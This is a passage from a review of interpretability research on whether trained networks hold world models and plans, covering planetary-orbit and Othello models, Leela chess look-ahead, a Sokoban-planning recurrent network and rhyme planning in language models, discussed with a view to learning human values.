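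Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested networks by how they learn new tasks. They first trained one on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to output the gravitational force on each planet. The forces it produced were badly wrong, although a network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's laws should have found the task easy. They searched for a formula to fit its answers and got a different one for each sample of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance. A comparison model given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

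The same paper trained Othello networks to reconstruct the board. Even when the networks got the board wrong, their version often allowed the same legal moves as the real one. In further tests, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. These results are compatible with the high probe scores. A probe that gets 99.5 percent of squares right would get all 64 right only about 73 percent of the time if its errors were independent. Vafa and colleagues also measured what the network relies on when it learns a new task, which probes do not measure.

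A network that models people might likewise merge two motives that lead to the same actions throughout the training data. It can predict those actions without distinguishing the motives, but a value learner would need to identify which one a person has.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit result to the training set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not compound. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. With two, the network learned something like Newton's account of planetary motion, and linear probes recovered the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100, it learned something like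 Kepler's account. The score for the force fell to about 0.9, but probes recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998.

The Keplerian network predicted more accurately, so anyone choosing between the two on accuracy would have rejected the one that represented force better. Liu and colleagues conclude that good prediction is necessary for a faithful world model but not sufficient. Their remedy worked because they already knew that Newton's laws need only two recent positions. Nobody knows a comparable restriction for modelling people, whose actions can depend on events from years ago.

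Chess gives a more direct test of whether a network has learned the rules. Balogh and Jelasity (*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, 2026) trained 24 chess networks and had each one play against programs that made only legal moves. The strongest program chose moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. Networks trained on the larger datasets made legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time in ordinary games, but all 24 could be led into illegal moves. One network was trained on 16 million Lichess games by standard next-move prediction. The strongest program led it into an illegal move in just under 40 percent of games that began with familiar openings and 86 percent of those that began with 60 random moves.

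Balogh and Jelasity also found that the board they could decode had little influence on most of the networks' moves. When one of their programs chose moves to confuse the board probe, the Lichess network sometimes replied illegally, but about four times in five the decoded board correctly showed that the reply was illegal. Karvonen's edits to the board did change the moves, and the difference probably depends on the layer. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, while Karvonen tried editing one layer at a time in an eight-layer network. After edits at the fifth layer, 85.5 percent of moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 42.5 percent after edits at the eighth and 41 percent without any edit. The network probably uses its board in the middle layers, and the last layer holds a copy that no longer affects the move, like activation b in the corridor example. Someone reading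 a person's values from a network could make the same mistake, by decoding a record that no longer affects the person's predicted behaviour.

### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their proof extracts the model from a series of choices the agent makes, without using its activations. Suppose an action leads to a certain outcome with an unknown probability. The agent will try the action ten times, and it can succeed by getting the outcome either at most r times or more than r times. Its first move reveals which it is aiming for.

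If P is 0.7, a perfect agent aims for "more than r" when r is 6, which succeeds 65 percent of the time. When r is 7 it switches to "at most r", which succeeds 62 percent of the time. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can conclude that P is between about 0.64 and 0.74. More trials narrow the range. For an imperfect agent, the theorem guarantees that

error in P ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

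Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If P is 0.5 and a flawless agent can handle goals with 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one must handle goals with 101 steps for the same bound to hold. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from the choices of agents that care only about the immediate next outcome.

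*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) describes P-learning, a method that starts from an agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. P-learning holds the Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate world model until it is consistent with them, whereas an ordinary learning algorithm adjusts the Q-values until they are consistent with the world.

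One goal is often not enough to determine the world model. For example, suppose an action can lead to room A, B or C, and reaching A is worth 1 to the agent while B and C are worth 0.5 each. If the action's Q-value is 0.75, it must lead to A half the time, but the other half could be any mixture of B and C. Now add a second goal, for which B is worth 1 and the other rooms 0.5. If the Q-value is again 0.75, the action leads to B half the time and never to C. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world with chance events, a suitable set of as many goals as there are states always determines the world model. In a deterministic world, a single goal is usually enough.

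In practice, far fewer goals were sometimes enough. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to four positions and extracted a world model from its Q-values. The model was also accurate about the arm's speed, although none of the goals involved speed. New policies trained entirely inside the extracted model performed almost optimally on goals that did involve speed.

Both theorems recover the dynamics of an environment, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. If Ann is part of the environment, these probabilities cover her behaviour too, and a complete table of them would predict her correctly even with the red and blue doors swapped. Someone would still have to notice that some entries describe a person, and then work out what she wants. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent can observe the full state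 of the environment, whereas a person's beliefs and wishes are hidden.

The extracted model does not reveal the host's own goals either. In a task where a car has to build up enough momentum to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained some agents on goals about position and others on goals about speed, and extracted nearly identical world models from both. P-learning also requires the agent's reward functions as an input. Richens and colleagues place these methods in a triangle of environment, goal and policy, where any two can be used to infer the third. Their theorem concerns inferring the environment, whereas a value learner has to infer the goal. To do that, it needs the policy of the modelled person, which is somewhere inside the host.

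## How a Sokoban network plans

The most detailed account of a decision process inside a trained network comes from studying one that plays Sokoban, a single-player puzzle game. This process chooses the network's own moves and isn't part of a model of a person. But a value learner would need to locate processes of this kind, and the Sokoban network is small enough for researchers to inspect every part of its memory.

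### Plans, searches and heuristics

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. An agent must form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

A collection of heuristics can imitate planning without meeting these conditions. One heuristic for Sokoban might be "if a box is next to a target, push it on". This fails when the target is at the mouth of a corridor and another box is at the far end, because the first box then blocks the way in. Adding "unless the target is at a corridor entrance" fixes that case. With enough exceptions like this, a player could solve many levels without representing what happens after the next push.

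Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define search more strictly in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The network must compare several complete or partial plans and select the one with the highest value. By this definition, a network could have a plan without having searched for it, for example by drafting one route and repairing it wherever the route ran into a wall.

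In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Both groups studied a network design called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, which keep a memory from one step to the next, and it runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

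The DRC has no built-in world model or search procedure. It learns by trial and error, from rewards for getting boxes onto targets and a small penalty for each step. Bush and colleagues trained one that solved 97.3 percent of new levels of the same kind as its training levels. DRC networks also solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps before starting. This suggested that they plan, but confirming it required looking inside the network.

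### Decoding a plan square by square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan on the squares the plan involved. For each square, they probed for the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. Both depend on the network's later moves, so the researchers labelled the squares after each game.

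Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. The researchers scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In the second layer, the probe for box pushes scored at least 0.91 for every direction. A baseline probe given only the contents of the same square on the board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. When the baseline was also given the eight surrounding squares, it scored about 0.4. Adding the surrounding activations to the input of the probe trained on the network barely improved its score, so the network seems to store this information square by square.

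Across the whole board, the decoded directions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow over successive rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. In one level, the planned route first took a box down a corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box and its target, but a longer route replaced this route within a few rounds. In other levels, the plan first had two boxes going to the same target, and later had one of them going to a different target.

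Extra time improves the plan. Over five forced pauses, the decoded plan matched the network's later actions more and more closely. Bush and colleagues built levels with the corridor trap described above. When the corridor was two squares long, the network solved at least half of the levels without a pause, but when it was 14 squares long, the network needed three pauses to do so. This is expected if the plan has to grow back from the far end of the corridor before it can affect the first push.

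The network can gain time to plan by taking extra steps. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually in the first five steps, although every step reduces its reward. The decoded plan improved about 60 percent faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other games. Forcing the network to wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

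Evaluation had the weakest support of the three conditions at this stage. The examples of revised plans came from levels the researchers had designed by hand, and they couldn't tell from the decoded routes why a bad one had disappeared.

### Making the network carry out another plan

To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which one box had a short and a long route to a target. Without intervention, the network took the short option. The researchers then steered it using vectors their probes had learned, adding the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route.

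| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| The box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

After an intervention, the decoded plan had usually changed to the long route as well. Similar interventions helped the network solve corridor levels that it otherwise failed when given no time to think. These results are much stronger evidence than Zhang's interventions on *Breakout*, because the researchers specified the new behaviour in advance and compared their vectors with random ones.

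On harder, standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the planned direction of a box at a single square. The box moved in the chosen direction 49.3 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked without getting the box obviously stuck. When they stopped intervening, the network usually returned to a better plan. The rest of the board still held the old plan, so the edit left the network with contradictory information.

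### The algorithm in the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained how another trained copy of the DRC constructs its plans. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for each square. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board, so there are 96 channels in total. The researchers inspected all 96 and identified 59 "path channels", many of which correspond to a single direction. If a "push right" channel is active at a square, a box that reaches the square will go right, so researchers can read the plan directly from the channels without a probe.

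The network builds routes with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. Some kernels start a route beside a box or a target. Others extend the route by one square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. They extend it straight ahead or, more weakly, around a corner.

A small example shows how the parts fit together. Take a three-by-three area with columns A to C from left to right and rows 1 to 3 from top to bottom. The box is at A1, the target is at C3, a wall fills B2, and the player can walk around the outside. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down. In a simplified version of the algorithm, these channels become active:

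| Round | Working forwards from the box | Working backwards from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Down" and "right" at A1 | "Right" at B3, "down" at C2 |
| 2 | "Down" at A2, "right" at B1 | "Right" at A3, "down" at C1 |

After two rounds, both routes are complete. On one, pushing down from A1 and A2 brings the box to A3, and pushing right from A3 and B3 brings it to the target. The other goes through B1, C1 and C2.

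The box can't take both routes, so the "down" and "right" channels compete at A1. Suppose each channel's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus its rival's old value. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, they become 0.4 and 0.15 after one round, and 0.45 and −0.175 after two. "Down" is now clearly ahead, and the extension kernels carry that choice along the rest of the route. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of competition in the real network. When they removed the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

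The network gives the path channels negative values at walls, and the kernels that extend routes spread these values too. With a wall at A3, the negative value spreads back through A2 and weakens "down" at A1. If this reduces "down" from 0.6 to 0.3, the next round gives −0.05 for "down" and 0.45 for "right", and the box takes the other route.

This pruning is the missing evidence that the network evaluates its plans. In one large level, a route growing back from the target ran into a wall. The negative values erased the route as far as an earlier fork, and a new route grew from there. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading 85.1% of the time in channels for moves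 more than about ten steps ahead, and 48.9% in channels for nearer moves.

The separate channels for distant moves also let two plans share a square. If one box must move right across a square and a second must later move down across it, the network stores the later push in a long-term channel, then transfers it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much the network relies on the path channels by erasing the values those channels carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the other group, still cut it by 41.3 percent.

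In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels to make the player choose a different move. Editing the box and player channels together succeeded in 88.1 percent of cases, meaning the player made at least one of the alternative moves. Editing only the box channels succeeded in 86.3 percent, and editing only the player channels in 53.2 percent, partly because the player channels have no effect while the player is pushing a box. The earlier box and player probes had scored 82.5 and 20.7 percent, respectively. The researchers attribute the difference to the probes' use of channels that merely correlate with the plan.

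The researchers also used their knowledge of the algorithm to repair a failure. On boards much larger than the ten-by-ten training boards, a route fades after 10 to 15 squares. They scaled up the kernels that update the network's memory, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level. The main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but the appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably correct.

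Path channels and extension kernels also appeared in four more networks with the same design, trained from different random starting points. Most of these networks also had a clear pattern of competition between directions. In the main network, that pattern appeared within the first 1 percent of training and kept its form until the end. This suggests that a reading of a network's internals may stay valid through further training, although the game and the reward never changed here.

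### A path-finder for one game

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They could not find a representation of how good each plan was, and extra thinking time did not help most on the levels where a standard search algorithm had to examine the most positions. The 2025 paper may explain why they found no such representation. The activations that store a route also largely serve as a measure of how good that route is. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network selects the route with the strongest activations. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

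These activations differ from an ordinary value estimate, however. The reward in training penalised every step, so a good estimate of a route's value should fall as the route gets longer. But when the researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes, 13 and 7 squares long and each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network tends to choose the route that connects first, which is usually the shortest because routes grow at a steady rate.

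The network therefore meets Bush and colleagues' three conditions, but it only partly meets the stricter definition of search. It forms alternatives, rejects impossible ones and chooses among the rest, but it does not calculate how much reward each would bring.

The goal also comes partly from the input, because every board displays its targets. The weights supply a general tendency to connect boxes to them. If a target is moved, the plan changes to match, but the network doesn't need to store a goal that an investigator could read or replace. Bush and colleagues also tried boards with no player, and the network still planned routes from boxes to targets. People's goals are rarely displayed this way. Nothing in the corridor marks the door that Ann wants, so a network that modelled her would have to infer her goal and store it somewhere.

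Within Sokoban, the method is fairly general. The network can plan for five or six boxes after training on four. It finds a new route when a wall appears and blocks the old one, but it sometimes keeps its old plan when a wall disappears and opens a shortcut. Bush and colleagues also found preliminary evidence of similar plans in a network without recurrent layers, where the routes develop from one layer to the next.

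Much of the algorithm depends on the game. The kernels encode one-square moves on a grid, and the network can work from both ends because boxes and targets are obvious places to start. Bush and colleagues describe it as a planning method well suited to Sokoban. Parts of the network's behaviour remain unexplained, including how it decides when to switch from one box to another.

### Plans in an unknown format

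Bush and colleagues found the plan because they made a good guess about its format. They also tested a natural alternative, that the network stores an ordered list of its next moves. Probes trained to predict the move one to ten steps ahead from an entire layer did only slightly better than probes given the raw board. Someone who had looked only for such a list might have concluded that the network had no plan.

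Bush and colleagues also trained the same network design on *Mini PacMan*, in which the player collects food while ghosts give chase. They found little sign of the player's path in the format that had worked for Sokoban. Limiting the probes to the next 16 steps gave better results, but the network often seemed to be heading for a particular pill or ghost instead of planning a fixed number of steps ahead. They concluded that their probes were detecting correlates of whatever the network used. They did not report probing for the ghosts' next moves, although the ghosts are the closest thing to modelled agents in these experiments.

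Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave the trained Sokoban network to teams of AI agents that had neither the results of Bush and colleagues' paper nor web access. The best system recovered 75.8 percent of that paper's main findings on average, but missed that the network plans from both ends. Other systems recovered between 6.1 and 19.2 percent, apparently because early on they chose unsuitable things to probe for. The research question was specifically about internal plans, which gave all the systems an advantage that an investigator of an unfamiliar network would lack. They may also have encountered the original paper in their training data.

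Another option is to train a flexible predictor on all the activations, without specifying in advance how a plan is encoded. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried this in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, before anyone had decoded the DRC's plans. They compared the DRC with MuZero, which has a built-in search and plans that are easy to read. Access to those plans raised the accuracy of predicting MuZero's next five moves from 40 to 87 percent. The DRC's activations improved predictions only moderately, and the researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from a plan or from a more convenient description of the board. The activations did not help at all in predicting whether the player would soon step on a randomly chosen blue square. The square had no effect on the reward, so the network may have ignored it.

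Language models and most other large networks have no memory laid out like a board, and even the look-ahead found in chess networks covers only part of what a planner does. If a probe for a plan fails in such a network, the plan may be absent or the investigator may have guessed the wrong format. Behaviour can help distinguish these possibilities. The DRC needed more time when a trap was further away, and this was a sign of planning that investigators could detect without knowing how the network stored its plan.

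## Look-ahead in chess networks and language models, and when it determines the output

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network in Leela Chess Zero looks ahead, meaning that it represents its own future moves and uses them to choose the present one. Leela is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, and it normally combines the network with a hand-written search that tries out sequences of moves. Jenner and colleagues switched the search off and studied only the policy network, which takes a single position and gives every legal move a probability. This network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and plays far better than most amateurs without any search. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which gave the researchers a good idea of where to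 start looking for a plan.

### Puzzles that reward look-ahead

Many good chess moves require no look-ahead. For example, a player can learn to recognise the pattern of a knight attacking two pieces at once and know that it is usually good. Jenner and colleagues therefore started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and selected the 22,500 most likely to need look-ahead. Each puzzle has one winning line, which begins with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. They kept a puzzle only if Leela assigned each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50 percent and a much smaller network assigned each of them at most 10 percent.

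In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only legal reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes no sense to a player who has not seen the checkmate.

Activation patching requires a second position to take activations from. Jenner and colleagues created one for each puzzle by making a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the winning move in Leela's evaluation but hardly affected the smaller network's choice. Such a change should matter mainly to a player who looks ahead. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

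They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is its probability. Patching the square where the third move would land, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88 at layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. They compared this with the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move would land. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

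Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which the third move influences the first. Attention heads copy information between squares, and one of them, L12H12, often copies it from the third move's destination to the first move's. This is one of the head's 4,096 connections, each of which links an ordered pair of squares. Cutting it alone lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together.

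Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece, such as a rook or a knight. In puzzles with longer winning lines, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's destination. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. This is expected if the network uses these heads to work out what a rook could attack from h4.

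A probe that was given the first move's destination identified the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a network with random weights. The 92 percent figure applies to puzzles that Leela solves and in which the reply is easy to predict. A probe would probably do worse in ordinary games, where several continuations may be equally good.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined later moves in the winning lines. The fifth move's destination also affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. The seventh move's destination had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. The head L12H12 carried information back from these later moves too, especially when the line ended in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, was more active when the line did not end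 in checkmate.

These results concern a single line of play, but search requires considering alternatives. Cruz found 609 puzzles in which Leela gave at least 30 percent probability to each of two first moves, which begin lines A and B. Patching the destination square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to play A's first move, and vice versa. The network therefore represents later moves in both lines at once, and each line's later moves support its own first move.

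It is less clear that the network compares the lines. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's probability raises A's, even if no part of the network weighs one against the other. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### The missing opponent

Every winning line in these puzzles includes a move by the opponent, who is the nearest thing in Leela to a modelled agent. In 83 percent of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that has just moved, so patching that square can't separate the two moves. When the reply lands on a different square, patching there has little effect. Cruz found no type of puzzle in which a separate second or fourth move played a significant direct role.

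Yet probes can decode the opponent's replies with high accuracy. Probes on a random network also decoded the second move fairly well, so some of the accuracy for that move comes from the position itself. The fourth move was harder to decode than the fifth, although it comes sooner, so Leela may represent the opponent's moves less directly than its own.

Leela may record the reply without any later part of the network using it, as with activation b in the corridor example. Alternatively, Leela could use the reply in any of three ways that patching would not reveal.

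One possible explanation is that the replies were too obvious, since Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles in which the small network gave the reply a probability of at least 50 percent. Patching can only reveal the effect of something that differs between the two positions. If Black would capture the knight in both, the patch replaces the representation of that capture with an almost identical one.

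Another possibility, which Jenner and colleagues also suggest, is that erasing the best reply does not lower the network's rating of the sacrifice. A sound sacrifice works against the best defence, so it works against weaker ones too. To lower the rating, the patch would have to introduce a better defence than the real one.

The third is that several components share the information, as Cruz suggests, so that changing one square leaves enough of it intact elsewhere.

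A different set of puzzles could help decide between these explanations. Suppose a small change to the board frees a black bishop to make a capture that refutes White's sacrifice. The researcher patches only the square where the bishop would land, using activations from the changed position. If Leela uses the reply to choose its move, the patch should make it less likely to play the sacrifice. If the effect appears only when the researcher patches several squares at once, the information is spread across squares. If it never appears, the network probably doesn't use the decoded reply.

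An investigator who relied on patching alone might have concluded that Leela does not represent the opponent's reply at all. The probe finds the reply's destination square, but it does not find a representation of the player who makes the move. Leela was trained on games between copies of itself, and its input labels each piece only as the current player's or the opponent's, so the best reply is whatever Leela would play from the other side of the board. The network can predict that move from its general knowledge of chess, without separately representing what the opponent wants or believes. A model of society would benefit more from such separate representations, because people differ from one another, as the players in Karvonen's data differed in skill.

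### Solutions that the network finds and discards

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, so their results could not show what happens when look-ahead finds the right move but Leela plays another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for such cases by finding the move Leela would play if it stopped after a given layer. They removed the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the usual output stage. In a tournament between these shortened networks, the one that stopped one layer early had an Elo rating of 1670, compared with 2268 for the full network.

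The last layer therefore helps a great deal overall, but in some puzzles the late layers discard a correct solution. Sandmann and colleagues used nearly the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues to collect 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

Look-ahead works normally in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination is again unusually important, and cutting the same connection in L12H12 lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. A probe for the third move reached 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. In one puzzle with a forced checkmate, cutting the connection reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent, so look-ahead was supporting the right move, but something else outweighed it.

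A simplified example with two legal moves shows how this can happen. Look-ahead gives a sacrifice a score of 2, and a quiet move has a score of 1. Converted to probabilities, these scores give the sacrifice 73 percent. The last layer then adds 2 to the quiet move's score, which lowers the sacrifice to 27 percent. Removing the contribution from look-ahead lowers it further, to 5 percent. The ablation correctly shows that look-ahead affects the output, but the network prefers the quiet move with or without it.

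In Leela, a preference for safe play appears to outweigh look-ahead. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3 percent involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent Leela plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues used scoring rules from an older version of Stockfish to measure what kind of position each layer's preferred moves lead to. Early and middle layers give more weight to attack, and later layers give more to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. When they steered the network at layer 13 to give those threats less weight, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

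On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led Leela to solve 519 it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved. Some of the new solutions had not appeared at any layer before, so the steering did more than stop the network from discarding its answers. It also made Leela's play bolder, which suits puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. Random steering vectors helped much less. A preference for safety is probably a main cause of the forgotten puzzles, but this experiment can't show that it is the only one.

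Steering was most effective when it targeted the opponent's threats, so the opponent seems to influence Leela's choice of move. That influence may reflect a general sensitivity to danger rather than a prediction of what this opponent will do next.

Leela's training did not favor caution in these positions. The policy network learns to predict the share of a search's effort that goes to each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of its effort went to the correct move. Leela also has an output that estimates who will win. In 97.0 percent of the puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the one after Leela's chosen move. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network learned a habit that works well in ordinary games and applied it to rare positions where it fails.

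Someone who read only Leela's middle layers would attribute to it a plan that it never carries out. The same problem could arise when a network models a person. Suppose the network represents Ann quitting her job to start a business, but its output predicts that she will stay. Ann may have considered quitting and decided against it, which would be evidence about her values. Or the network's late layers may push the prediction toward whatever most people do.

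### Rhymes at the end of the line

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of whether it looks further ahead, because the second line must end in a rhyme with the first. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

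The researchers trained an auxiliary network to break Haiku's activations into features, each ideally standing for one concept. At the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line, they found active features for "rabbit". When they suppressed these features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" much more often, and the earlier words changed to suit it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make Haiku end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders cannot reproduce.

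The change in the earlier words matters because a model can anticipate a word without planning for it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a representation as a plan only if it causes a later word (forward planning) and also shapes the words that lead up to it (backward planning). In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" could come before any capital city's name, so the representation probably did not shape the words leading up to "Austin".

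In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for planned rhymes in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the final word of the second line much better than probes at the next few positions did. That word was on average eight tokens away. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequency.

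Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use this information. They replaced the activations at the line break with those from a first line that ended in a different sound, such as "fear" instead of "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, patching the most effective layer made the second line rhyme with the new word 63 percent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in these models, so they seem to use that word directly when generating the rhyme. The line break comes just after it and may contain information about its sound that later computation doesn't use.

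In Gemma-3-27B, the most effective place to patch moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Five attention heads account for most of the transfer. When Ma and Rui changed only the information these heads carried from the last word to the line break, the new rhyme appeared 57 percent of the time. These experiments used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 63 percent figure is 48 to 78 percent.

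Ma and Rui could not tell whether Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break when it runs without intervention. An ablation by Maar and colleagues partly answers this. The model still rhymed and planned well when they blocked its attention to only the line break or only the last word, but not when they blocked both. Either position can therefore supply the rhyme, and altering the line break can redirect the model even though the model can do without it. Planning was best with both available, which suggests that the line break normally contributes something.

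Size alone does not explain why Gemma-3-27B differs from the other models. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break also works well in Gemma2 9B, which is much smaller than the Qwen and Llama models where patching failed.

### Does the planned rhyme shape the line?

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights and describe implicit planning as universal among them. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the second line's rhyme in every model, and often the words leading up to it. Without steering, Gemma2 9B ended one couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steering the model towards "-ight" changed that line to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

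A test of this preparation used second lines that the models had written. It removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to fill in the end. If the rest of the line leads naturally to "light", the model should produce a word with that sound even without a first line to rhyme with. Every model produced the intended sound more often than chance. For lines written under steering, the models produced the new sound about as often as they produced the original sound for normal lines.

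Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets, using Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. In the larger models, steering changed the rhyme to the chosen one about 40 percent of the time, which is good evidence of forward planning. But steered models produced the new rhyme equally often whether the preceding words came from the steered line or the original one, so the steered line's earlier words did little to make that rhyme more likely.

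The studies may have reached different results because they used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the words before it. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme, so their test could detect a weaker effect. Their sample also included Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, the two sizes of Gemma in which steering at the line break has a pronounced effect. Both studies found that planning gets stronger in larger models.

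Most of the open models also seem to plan a sound more than a particular word, whereas Haiku's plan for "rabbit" was more specific. When Maar and colleagues steered between "light" and "night", which rhyme, the probability of either word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B.

The clearest example of backward planning covers a much shorter distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next noun determines whether "a" or "an" is correct. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the larger model wrote the article. Removing them made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely.

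The features raise the probability of "an" partly through other features, including some that represent the choice of article. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features while holding all the model's other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. Maar and colleagues got a similar result with questions. Steering towards a different answer changed the article in front of it in all 23 models.

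### Represented, used and decisive

A network can represent a future move or word without using it, and even one it uses may not determine the output. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to compare the represented move or word with the network's final choice and check that changing the representation changes that choice.

| Represented future | Decodable? | Does changing it affect the output? | Does it decide the output? |
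|---|---|---|---|
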